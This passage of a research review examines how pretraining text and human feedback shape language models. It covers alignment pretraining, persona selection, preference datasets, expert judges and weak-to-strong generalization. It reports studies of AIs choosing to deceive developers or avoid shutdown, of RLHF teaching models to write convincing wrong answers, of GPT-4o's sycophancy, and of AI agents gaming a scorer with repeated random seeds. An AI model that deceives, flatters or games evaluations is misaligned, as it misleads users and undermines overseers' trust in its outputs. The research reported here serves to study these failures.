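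The researchers acknowledge that because each pair contained stories from two different stages of training, a judge that likes predictable stories is hard to tell apart from one that likes stories from later stages. They tried to build pairs that differed only in predictability but couldn't, because sampling more randomly made the stories less coherent as well as less predictable. When the two researchers read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, they preferred the more predictable story in six. This supports the suspicion that typicality and quality are also hard to separate in HelpSteer.

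### Adding text about how AIs behave

The pretrained model's influence could be useful if developers can choose what it learns. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training text about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were also trained on millions of machine-written documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and well for the other.

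The test described situations in which an AI had two options, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The added text included documents matching the "article" questions but not the "textbook" questions.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
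| Added documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Random choice would score 50%, so the model trained on ordinary text showed little preference between the answers, and the documents about bad behavior only brought its score to chance. The documents about good behavior had a much clearer effect, which carried over to questions those documents hadn't covered.

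All four models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. With a prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behavior, the model pretrained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose pretraining text included documents about well-behaved AIs. These documents made up only 1% of the pretraining text, yet post-training did not remove the difference they made. Adding them only at the very end of pretraining worked nearly as well.

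Only about a tenth of the preference pairs concerned safety. Tice and colleagues point out that the safety examples in their post-training data mostly dealt with misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, rather than deception or power-seeking. The preference pairs may have contained little about the tested behavior, much as Christian and colleagues' comparisons probably contained little about love and freedom. After post-training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs did better than the one trained on ordinary text, so models don't simply copy what is in their pretraining data.

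OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tests a stronger model, about the size of o4-mini. The researchers used 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents to train two copies of a pretrained model, one on documents about well-behaved AIs and the other on documents about badly behaved AIs. A third copy skipped this stage, which developers call midtraining because it comes between pretraining and post-training. The researchers then trained all three copies to reason, using reinforcement learning on math and programming, with no safety training.

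On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though closer together. The differences mostly disappeared on more realistic tests. In conversations, the model trained on documents about good AIs and the one trained on documents about bad AIs usually behaved about equally well, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. When acting as agents, the three had similar average scores. Reinforcement learning generally affected the results more than the documents did.

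OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have helped by making alignment more salient, regardless of how the AIs in them behaved. The experiment used far less added text than the full-pretraining version of Tice and colleagues' study, and introduced it later. It also left out preference training, so it doesn't show how human feedback would have changed the difference. But until someone finds a similar effect in realistic use, the results suggest that the drop from 45% to 9% is limited to a particular kind of question.

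### Post-training as the choice of a character

Anthropic's *persona selection model* (2026) is a general account of how pretraining and post-training fit together. To predict human writing, a model has to predict what many kinds of people and fictional characters would say, so it learns to simulate them. Given a conversation between a user and an AI assistant, a pretrained model writes what such an assistant would plausibly say. On this account, post-training mostly makes that character more definite by promoting helpful and knowledgeable replies and suppressing harmful ones. The longer version compares the language model to an actor or author, and the assistant to one of its characters.

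This would explain how a little feedback can have wide effects. Picking one character out of a million equally likely ones takes only about 20 bits of information. Once training has made a character likely, the model can fill in the other traits it associates with that character, including ones no rater judged. It would also mean that some of what people credit to feedback was already part of the character.

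The discussion of *the persona selection model* on the forum LessWrong is based mainly on two findings about fine-tuning. Models trained to write insecure code can become harmful in unrelated conversations, as if the training had selected a malicious character. A model trained to use outdated names for birds answered other questions as if it were in the 19th century, for example giving the number of US states as 38.

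One commenter there objects that the account could have explained the opposite results just as well. Most insecure code comes from well-meaning programmers who don't know better, so if the models had stayed harmless, supporters could have said that training had selected a careless character. The commenter would find predictions made in advance much more convincing. A defender of the account replies that the code in the experiment looked malicious because it contained security holes that nobody had asked for. The two don't agree on that, but the commenter admits that the bird names are harder to explain away.

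The midtraining results don't fully fit a simple version of the account. If training on text about well-behaved AIs makes a well-behaved character more likely, as it did in Tice and colleagues' test, then training on text about badly behaved AIs should make a model worse. In OpenAI's conversation tests, it didn't. Supporters could reply that a model learns about good behavior from stories of bad behavior, but then it is hard to predict how any document will affect a model.

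The forum post *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* notes that the account also doesn't specify how much of a model's behavior the character explains. Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion asks whether the pretraining text contains anything like the way GPT-4o, an earlier ChatGPT model, drew some users into unhealthy attachments. If it doesn't, post-training may have taught that behavior by rewarding engagement.

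Others expect the account to become less accurate as developers spend more on reinforcement learning. Long training on difficult tasks could gradually distort the assistant, for example by changing what it treats as honest when honesty makes a task harder to complete. The resulting assistant might still derive from characters in the pretraining text but no longer resemble any of them.

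## What do human judgments contain that the model cannot infer?

Llama 70B couldn't guess that an imaginary reader loved poems about the sun, because its instructions contained no clue to this. To find out how often a model can't infer real people's judgments, researchers can give it some human input, such as a person's past ratings, an interview or a few cases that a doctor has scored, and measure how much its predictions improve. The improvement shows roughly what the input contained that the model couldn't work out.

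### One person's taste

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues had 1,500 people from 75 countries chat with 21 language models. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a sliding scale. Among American participants, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of winning against three others picked at random, compared with 25% by chance. People mostly agreed that they wanted factual, fluent and helpful answers, rating the importance of these qualities at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. Their ratings of how important it was for a model to reflect their own values averaged 54 and varied much more.

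Two years later, 530 of these people returned for a second experiment. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked them to compare four versions of Llama without knowing which was which. The first was the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The second was trained on everyone's PRISM ratings pooled together, and the third also learned a short code for each participant from that person's own ratings. The fourth had a written description of the participant in its prompt.

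| Version | First answer chosen | Average rating out of 100, compared with ordinary Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.0% | |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Trained on pooled and personal ratings | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the gain came from the pooled ratings, and personal ratings added only about 1.5 points. Longer answers also accounted for some of the gain, since both trained versions wrote more than ordinary Llama. The version with a description wrote the shortest answers, which explains much of its poor result.

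The median PRISM participant supplied only 19 comparisons, too few to conclude that people's tastes hardly differ. At 0.20 bits per comparison, as in the earlier worked example, that is less than 4 bits, enough to sort people into about 16 types. Their tastes seem fairly stable, since 92% of participants agreed that what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave still reflected their preferences.

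Kirk, Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o simulate each participant, using that person's demographics and written statements. When shown the participant's four conversations, it picked their favorite 40.1% of the time. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favorite 68.8% of the time, so the simulation was about a third of the way from chance to that level. When GPT-4o held its own conversations instead, its accuracy fell to 32.3%. In aggregate, though, the simulated rankings reproduced the four versions' overall popularity almost perfectly. GPT-4o could evidently predict what people tend to like much better than what a given person would like. A newer model might do better.

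*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) measures how much a good description of a user's wishes could add. Reward models given no information about the user picked the answer that suited that user 70–75% of the time, because many personal wishes overlap with ordinary ideas of a helpful answer. A judge given the user's own criteria was right 98–99% of the time. If both were calibrated, the criteria would add about 0.7 bits of information per comparison. This is probably close to the maximum, because the test uses the same criteria to define the right answer.

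### Groups and countries

A model can often infer how groups differ in their opinions. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested whether models could predict the direction of differences between groups on opinion surveys. The study's own model, which used no interviews, was right 84.3% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, given a few examples, were right 82.9% and 80.9% of the time, and a statistical model based on demographics was right 76.8% of the time.

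But a model may know about a group's values without expressing them. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers to everyday requests, written to reflect different values. These values varied along two scales, one from traditional and religious to secular, and the other from economic and physical security to individual autonomy. For example, a reply to someone grieving might draw on faith or observe that healing takes time.

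In every country, people's choices spread widely over both scales. The researchers gave the same requests to 21 models, and nearly all the English answers were on the secular and individual side, in a region that contained only 41% of the participants' scores. Each participant saw only about 14 requests relevant to these scales, so some of the spread among people is chance, but chance wouldn't put all 21 models in the same region.

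This narrowness limits what a model can learn from human labels, because raters can only choose among the answers they see. Only 15% of sets of four ordinary samples from a model included an answer that expressed traditional values. When the researchers asked a model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%, so the models could already write such answers.

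To see how much this mattered, Zhang, Milli and colleagues had GPT-4o label pairs of answers to PRISM's requests according to a chosen value, such as tradition, and trained Llama models on the labels. Models trained on ordinary samples beat the originals on that value only about half the time, even when the samples came from 21 different models. Those trained on the varied answers from a single model won about 70–90% of the time. This shows that a disappointing result from human feedback can come from the answers people were offered, though it doesn't measure human tastes, since GPT-4o supplied the labels.

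The team used the varied answers to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people compared answers to each of 2,582 requests, so researchers can separate disagreement between people from differences between requests.

### Experts' standards

A doctor may recognize a poor answer without being able to write a complete rule for spotting one. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) tested how much of this judgment a model can reproduce from a published scoring guide. They collected 9,217 physicians' scores for written answers, then used GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to score the same answers. The table shows how often the best of the three models agreed with a physician, and how often physicians agreed with one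 another.

| Task | Best model | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Published diagnostic puzzles | 87% | 92% |
| Reasoning on practice cases | 82% | 77% |
| Real emergency cases | 91% | 88% |
| Landmark diagnostic cases | 68% | 67% |
| Treatment decisions | 84% | 95% |

The best model on each task matched the physicians on three tasks and fell short on two, but the best model varied by task. On the landmark cases, Gemini agreed with physicians 68% of the time, GPT-5 30%, and Claude 28%. Someone without any physicians' scores wouldn't have known which model to trust.

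Fine-tuning on a small number of scores raised agreement substantially. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B, a much smaller model, on 2 to 46 cases per task. Its agreement rose from 82% to 92% on the diagnostic puzzles. On the landmark cases, it rose from 46% to 61% after training on 93 scored answers to two cases. Putting five scored examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning was unreliable, and on one task it lowered agreement from 76% to 67%.

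The physicians' scores probably conveyed how strictly to grade, as well as medical knowledge. On the diagnostic puzzles, Claude's scores averaged 71%, while the physicians' averaged 88%. A published guide may define each score without specifying how generous to be, but a few examples can show this. Buckley and colleagues suggest that researchers could retrain their judge on scores from a different panel, such as specialists instead of generalists. Retraining would make little sense if all physicians were reporting the same medical facts.

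Other medical studies find that agreement between models and experts depends on the question. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, reports that GPT-4o agreed closely with experts on the quality of medical images but less on mental and behavioral health. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a study in which more than 400 physicians' ratings of real cases differed substantially from those of matched AI evaluators.

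AI judges seem particularly weak at recognizing when there isn't enough information. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), the stricter of two comparison clinicians judged that 52% of answers handled the uncertainty appropriately. The four AI judges' approval rates were 14 to 32 percentage points higher. The most lenient clinician approved 70%, though, so part of that gap is no larger than the disagreement among clinicians. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) found that physicians declined to judge an answer more often when they thought the question was hard, while seven of nine AI judges declined at most 0.51% of the time.

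Models can apply experts' standards well once experts have written them down. In *PRBench* (2025), experts in professional fields wrote detailed criteria for each task. When judging whether an answer met these criteria, two of the AI judges agreed with experts slightly more than two experts agreed with each other. Some expert standards are already in print. *ResearchQA* (2025) extracted criteria from survey articles and found that they brought AI judges closer to experts' preferences.

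Models are worse than people at writing the criteria for judging answers. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that the same model judges were about 27 percentage points more accurate with human criteria than with their own. The researchers picked pairs of answers in which the worse one looked better, for example by being longer, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary pairs.

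The criteria that models missed often relied on information they surely had learned. For example, a walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks and accessible routes, and an explanation of blockchain for grandparents should avoid jargon. A model asked what elderly walkers need would probably mention rest breaks, so the human criteria help here by eliciting relevant knowledge. *RubricRAG* (2026) found something similar when models wrote criteria for answers to specific questions. The models' criteria were sensible but generic, and showing the models human criteria for similar questions brought their criteria closer to what people would have written.

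### A person's circumstances and recent events

The best way to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old depends on the child, who may have just visited a space museum or may be afraid of the dark. Neither the pretraining text nor a rater who has never met the child can supply this information, so someone has to tell the model.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) measured how much such information helps a model predict a person's answers. An AI voice interviewer talked with each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their life stories and their views on society. Participants also answered the General Social Survey, a standard questionnaire, and took it again two weeks later. The researchers have since updated the study with Claude Opus 5.5, which predicted each person's answers to 150 of the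 survey's questions.

| What the model knew about the person | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing (always choosing the most common answer) | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographics barely helped even a very capable model predict individuals. A simulation based on demographics matched the real person 61% of the time, and matched a generic simulation, which represented no specific person, 75% of the time. With the interview and the survey answers, the simulation matched the person more often than it matched the generic simulation.

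The interview contained direct answers to only about one question in ten, and a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student is unlikely to have a supervisor at work. The model made these inferences by applying general knowledge to facts the participant had supplied.

Much of a long interview is redundant. After the researchers removed a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only to 67.1%, so the remaining fifth provided about three-quarters of the gain over demographics. But in games where participants divided real money, interviews didn't improve the model's predictions, which were no better than guessing the average choice. What people say about themselves may be a poor guide to how they act when money is involved.

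A pretrained model also lacks information about events after its training data ends, and comparisons can supply it only if one of the answers is already up to date. Liu, Shi and Sun take an example from PRISM in which a user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model named Jacob Zuma, who had left office in 2018. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, and the user preferred that answer.

### Where readers want citations

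Sometimes a model learns somebody else's standard from its training text. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, showed people pairs of Wikipedia sentences and asked which one should have a citation. The sentences carried editorial tags such as "citation needed" or "vague". After quality checks, the researchers compared 402 people's judgments on 2,596 pairs with the choices of 11 models.

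People chose sentences with the "citation needed" tag 58.7% of the time. Every model except Llama 1B chose them more often, and Llama 70B did so 74.8% of the time. Llama 1B chose almost at random throughout the study. The models chose sentences containing numbers or personal names less often than people did. Ando and Harada suspect the models learned the habits of Wikipedia's editors from their training data.

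Overall, the best model matched people's choices 62.7% of the time. Only one person judged each pair, so we can't tell how much better another person would have done. Training on about half the pairs provided some evidence that the labels contained more than the models had inferred. It improved agreement by about 10% or more in relative terms for Llama 1B and Mistral Large, and by 9% for Llama 3B. Llama 70B and Mistral Small got slightly worse, so training on the labels didn't correct the model that had overselected the tagged sentences most.

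### Labels as evidence and as decisions

Neither the editors nor the readers in that study were wrong about citations. An editor who adds the tag decides that an encyclopedia should support the statement with a source, and a reader who picks a sentence says they would like to be able to check it. These labels establish what people want, whereas other labels are evidence about a fact that doesn't depend on who does the labeling, such as whether a patient has pneumonia.

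A label can report a fact or express a preference, and the difference shows when a very good model disagrees with the label. If a physician and a model disagree about whether a patient has pneumonia, either could be mistaken, and a scan might show which. If a model predicts that a grieving user will prefer the secular reply and the user picks the one about faith, the model was wrong. Many labels combine fact and preference. When a physician scores a diagnosis, for example, the score depends on whether the diagnosis is correct and on how much credit the physician thinks a nearly correct one deserves.

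A better model needs fewer labels of the first kind. It also needs fewer of the second kind if one counts only information, since choices that a model could predict perfectly would tell it nothing new. But the choices would still matter, just as an election would still be necessary if a pollster could predict every vote, because the votes decide who governs. The forecast is worth following only as long as it matches what voters choose, and they can change their minds.

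Even if a model predicted everyone's ratings perfectly, someone would still have to decide how to weigh one group's satisfaction against another's. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues simulated letting small groups of PRISM's American participants pick one model for everybody. Groups of 100 white participants tended to pick models that the whole sample liked better than those picked by representative groups of the same size, but non-white participants were worse off.

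Not every choice between answers should be given this kind of authority, though. In *PRISM-X*, training on people's ratings made the models more sycophantic and more inclined to act like a friend, because participants rewarded both. Someone who quickly picks the more flattering of two answers probably hasn't decided that an AI should flatter people. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues also warn that a person's preferences can conflict with their own interests or with other people's.

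### How much a written principle can settle

People can make these decisions by writing general rules instead of judging one answer at a time. A rule such as "mention faith only if the user does" settles thousands of cases, and Constitutional AI relies on a list of such rules. If a model can apply them reliably, a few hundred words could replace a very large number of comparisons.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) provide good evidence in *Support Vector Rubrics* that short written criteria can convey a lot about what makes an answer better. They started with about 36,600 preference comparisons and had a language model propose criteria that distinguished the better answer from the worse one. They kept the useful criteria in a bank and trained a small program to choose six for each new request. On RubricBench, a judge using the chosen criteria reached 82.8% accuracy, compared with 59.0% using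 criteria it wrote itself and 83.1% using criteria that people had written for each request.

People didn't write any of the criteria in the bank, but finding them took tens of thousands of comparisons, so the method still relied on human judgments, in condensed form. It did less well on safety, reaching 83.8% compared with 92.5% for human criteria. Sun and colleagues attribute this gap to rare distinctions, such as exactly when to refuse.

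Principles can also leave cases undecided. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) distinguishes comparisons in which every principle favors the same answer from those in which principles conflict or none favors either answer. When principles conflict or favor neither answer, the labeler has to decide. More specific principles conflict less often, but they may apply to fewer cases. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) adds that annotators who repeatedly favor "be helpful" over a competing principle are setting a priority, even if the official list doesn't rank the two.

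Developers could also write that ranking down, and each addition would leave fewer cases to settle individually. Buckley and colleagues' results suggest that some examples would still be useful, because their AI judges' average scores for the same answers differed by up to 17 percentage points even though the judges had the scoring guides. A principle followed by a few dozen worked cases may convey a decision better than either alone.

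### What laboratories still buy

Leading laboratories still pay for human judgment, although AI labels are far cheaper. Mercor, which supplies them with training data, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier. About 91% of that revenue came from companies that build AI models, and Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to *The AI "Data Factory" Behind OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026, in Chinese), which relays reporting by the news site The Information. Around two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to its workers, who include lawyers, doctors, writers and researchers with doctorates.

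Much of this work no longer consists of choosing between two answers. The Chinese news site ifeng's *Their New Job Is Teaching AI to Replace Them* (2026) describes a project in which several hundred people wrote requests that a user might make, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results. In a later project, which was closer to traditional feedback, workers judged whether a chatbot had followed instructions and used a suitable tone with real users. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform every week.

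The ifeng feature attributes the demand to a lack of automatic tests. A program can check whether code runs, but no comparable test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies pay professionals to define good work. This fits the finding that models apply expert criteria better than they write them. But the spending is only indirect evidence that professionals add information a model lacks, since the companies may be buying some of the data to test models, and a model might have been able to infer even an expensive label.

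Demand may also shift. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year and hopes to win Chinese model developers as customers. Some researchers think simulated software environments, in which a model learns by completing tasks, could replace human feedback in some settings. In July 2026, Mercor announced that it was buying Deeptune, a startup that designs such environments.

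## What happens when human judgments are less accurate than the model?

When a label reports a fact, the rater can be wrong, and the model may already be more accurate. Models are more accurate than people at some judgments, such as whether a blog post was written by a man. The earlier bit counts don't reveal this problem, because they count everything a label conveys, including the rater's mistaken beliefs.

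Suppose a rater mistakenly believes that astronauts on the moon could see the Great Wall of China, and prefers explanations of the moon landing that include this claim. A model that learns from these preferences will predict the rater's choices more accurately, but its explanations of the moon landing will become less accurate.

The harm from wrong labels depends on whether the errors are random or systematic. Suppose raters mark statements as true or false and are right 80% of the time. If their errors are random, the correct answer is still the most likely label for every statement, so a model that always predicts the most likely label could be right every time. But if the raters always mislabel a recognizable kind of statement that makes up a fifth of the total, a model that predicts their labels perfectly will also be right only 80% of the time.

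### A strong model with a weak teacher

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem at OpenAI by using small models in place of fallible people. They trained a small model, the teacher, on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a much stronger pretrained model, the student, on the teacher's labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the student on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. Their main measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

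gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

In one image-recognition test, the teacher was right 56.6% of the time and the ceiling was 74.9%. The student trained on the teacher's labels scored 64.2%, which closed about 42% of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

The main experiments used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had about ten million times the training compute of the smallest.

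| Task | Gap recovered by simple fine-tuning | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tests | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, up to about 40% or more when teacher and student were closer in size | Passing labels through models of intermediate size |
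| Predicting preferences in ChatGPT's training data | About 10%, almost never over 20% | First training the student to write the compared answers, without showing it the ratings |

The confidence method adds a term to the training objective that rewards the student for making confident predictions, even when they differ from the teacher's. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the typical recovery on language tests from about 25% to nearly 80%.

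The weak result on preferences matters most for RLHF, since predicting preferences is what a reward model does. Burns and colleagues leave open why it was so much worse than the others. A student model can only outperform its teacher by using what it learned in pretraining, and it may have learned less about what ChatGPT's raters liked than about grammar or science. But this is only a guess, and pretrained models later did well at labeling general helpfulness themselves, which is some evidence against it.

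### When the student copies its teacher's mistakes

Fine-tuning rewards the student for matching the teacher's labels, including the wrong ones. With unlimited data, the student should copy the teacher perfectly and recover none of the gap. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this even within a single pass through the data. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have recovered about 5 more percentage points of the gap on preferences and 15 on the language tests, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

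A smaller experiment shows why the pattern of errors matters. The researchers took a model's internal representation of science questions and let the teacher use only part of it, while the student could use all of it. The student could therefore reproduce any mistake the teacher made, and it did little better than the teacher. The researchers then took correct labels and flipped some at random until they were only as accurate as the teacher's. A student trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels. Finally, they added random flips to the teacher's own labels. The student learned to ignore the flips, but it ended up only about as accurate as the original teacher.

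Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did, which is encouraging. But human mistakes may be easier to copy than a small model's, because pretraining gives a model much more practice at predicting what people write, including their mistakes. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that this could make their results too optimistic. Canavan and colleagues cite later research in which fine-tuning on erroneous human labels could leave models worse than they were after pretraining.

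### Later theory and a return to preferences

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, describe exactly when a student wins, for students simple enough to analyze. Such a student might be a new final layer on a network that is otherwise frozen. It can represent some of the teacher's errors, which it inherits, but not others, which it filters out. In the simplest case,

teacher's error = inherited part + filtered part

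student's error = inherited part + floor

where the floor is the error the student would make even with perfect labels. The student beats the teacher when the filtered part is larger than the floor.

A teacher's accuracy doesn't determine how useful its labels are. In an example from Li and Cai, the teachers have an average squared error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. These numbers would fit if the teacher's error had two parts, 1 and 4, and the student's error were a floor of 2 plus whichever part it inherited.

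Unlabeled data can't determine which teacher to trust more either. Li and Cai construct two situations that look identical without correct labels but require opposite choices. A limited number of correct labels can distinguish them, and the number needed depends on what remains uncertain about the teachers, not on the size of the student's representation.

Other theories attribute the student's success to some advantage over the teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three: greater capacity, stronger limits on how closely the student fits the labels, and stopping training early. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) studied a mathematical model of image recognition and found that, with plenty of data, the student corrects wrong labels early in training but can get worse again if training continues too long.

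The student's improvement over its teacher can be large. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyzes a simple kind of network in which the student's error can shrink as the square of the teacher's. Ignoring constants, a teacher with an error of 0.1 could produce a student with an error of 0.01. The paper also identifies conditions under which the student doesn't improve on the teacher.

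Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied chat preferences again in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, using a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best recovered 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days searching for better methods and recovered 97%.

The agents' result needs some caution. They never saw the correct labels, but they could have their predictions scored against those labels as often as they liked. The search therefore used outside information, much as the search for 13 good multipliers did, and some agents exploited the scoring by trying many random seeds and keeping the best. When the researchers applied one of the top methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production data, the gain was only half a point, within the noise. They suspect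 they didn't draw out the model's preferences well enough, since they tried only one simple way of asking for them.

### Approval that rises without correctness

In RLHF, the model writes new answers and learns which ones raters approve, whereas in weak-to-strong experiments it learns from a fixed set of examples labeled by the teacher. A model trained with RLHF can therefore learn to write wrong answers that raters mistake for correct ones. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a coding problem.

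For the questions, the researchers trained one model with a reward model built for the task and another with a reward model built from general chat preferences. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because human evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

They then gave 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering three minutes to judge each answer, and gave 10 students with programming experience ten minutes to judge each program. The judges saw outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

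| | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three settings. The last column covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so it shows that the wrong outputs became more convincing.

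These figures may not apply to ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the original code that made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. They corrected and reran one of the experiments and found no support for the original claims. The table is therefore better evidence of what can happen when a reward is badly flawed than of how often standard training misleads people.

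### The flattering version of GPT-4o

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT is a clearer case from a real product. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

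The checks before release had a similar weakness. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, none of which measured flattery, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers found its behavior slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

A thumbs-up can accurately show that someone liked an answer, but it's a mistake to treat it as evidence that the answer was good for them. More ratings of the same kind wouldn't have corrected that mistake. However, OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment, so we can't tell how much of the model's flattery came from the ratings.

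### Reward models that exaggerate human tastes

Raters' tastes can also become stronger when a reward model learns them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared people's and models' preferences for five features of an answer: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. GPT-4o rewrote answers so that the two versions in each pair differed mainly in one feature. For example, one version might state specific benefits of exercise while the other said only that exercise "supports health". Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared their majority choice with the choices of four reward models and three AI judges.

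The reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs on average, and on more than half of pairs for jargon and vagueness. Across the five features, the reward models tended to choose the option with more of a feature (a correlation of +0.36), while people tended slightly to choose the one with less (−0.12).

Reward models and people both strongly preferred lists, and they disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs. People chose the flattering answer about 50% of the time, and reward models chose it about as often, but the AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it about 75–85% of the time. Replacing human raters with these judges could therefore have made flattery worse.

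Some of the bias probably comes from the preference data. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers used jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. For lists, the figure was 65.5%. If a reward model has no other way to tell which answer is better, it will be most accurate if it always chooses the one with jargon, so a slight preference in the data can become a consistent one in the model. Like typicality bias, this can happen even if raters mostly choose well.

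The researchers tried to correct the reward models by adding training pairs that marked an answer with one of these features as worse than an answer without it. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and they favored jargon and vagueness much less. But disagreement about flattery rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the models had already favored flattery slightly less than people did and the new data widened that gap.

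### Whether better raters would solve the problem

Many of these failures involve people who were rushed or weren't experts, so better pay, more expertise or help from AI might prevent them. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) provides some of the best evidence that more accurate judgments change the result. Its experiments used small models to write flawed example answers for larger ones and to make flawed comparisons.

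The larger models learned to outperform the flawed examples they were trained on, though they did much worse than models trained on correct ones. Further training with DPO on the flawed comparisons brought little or no improvement. But on math problems, DPO improved the model when the comparisons were always correct, even though the example answers were still flawed.

Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to the KL penalty. When the comparisons are unreliable, the penalty has to be so strong that the model can't unlearn the mistakes it learned from the examples.

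They then repeated the experiment with people, who had one or two minutes to write an answer and up to a minute to compare two. One worker, asked to explain a "random forest", described a natural forest missing from maps. A model's answer correctly described a machine-learning method, and a worker comparing the two chose the model's. The hurried comparisons had effects more like those of reliable comparisons than unreliable ones, presumably because judging these answers was easier than writing them.

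This suggests a different use for human comparisons. Ye and colleagues had people choose between each example answer and a new one from a model, replaced the examples that lost, and retrained the model from scratch. This worked better than DPO, whether the judges were people or small models. Replacing examples without a judge made the results worse, so even unreliable judgments were useful.

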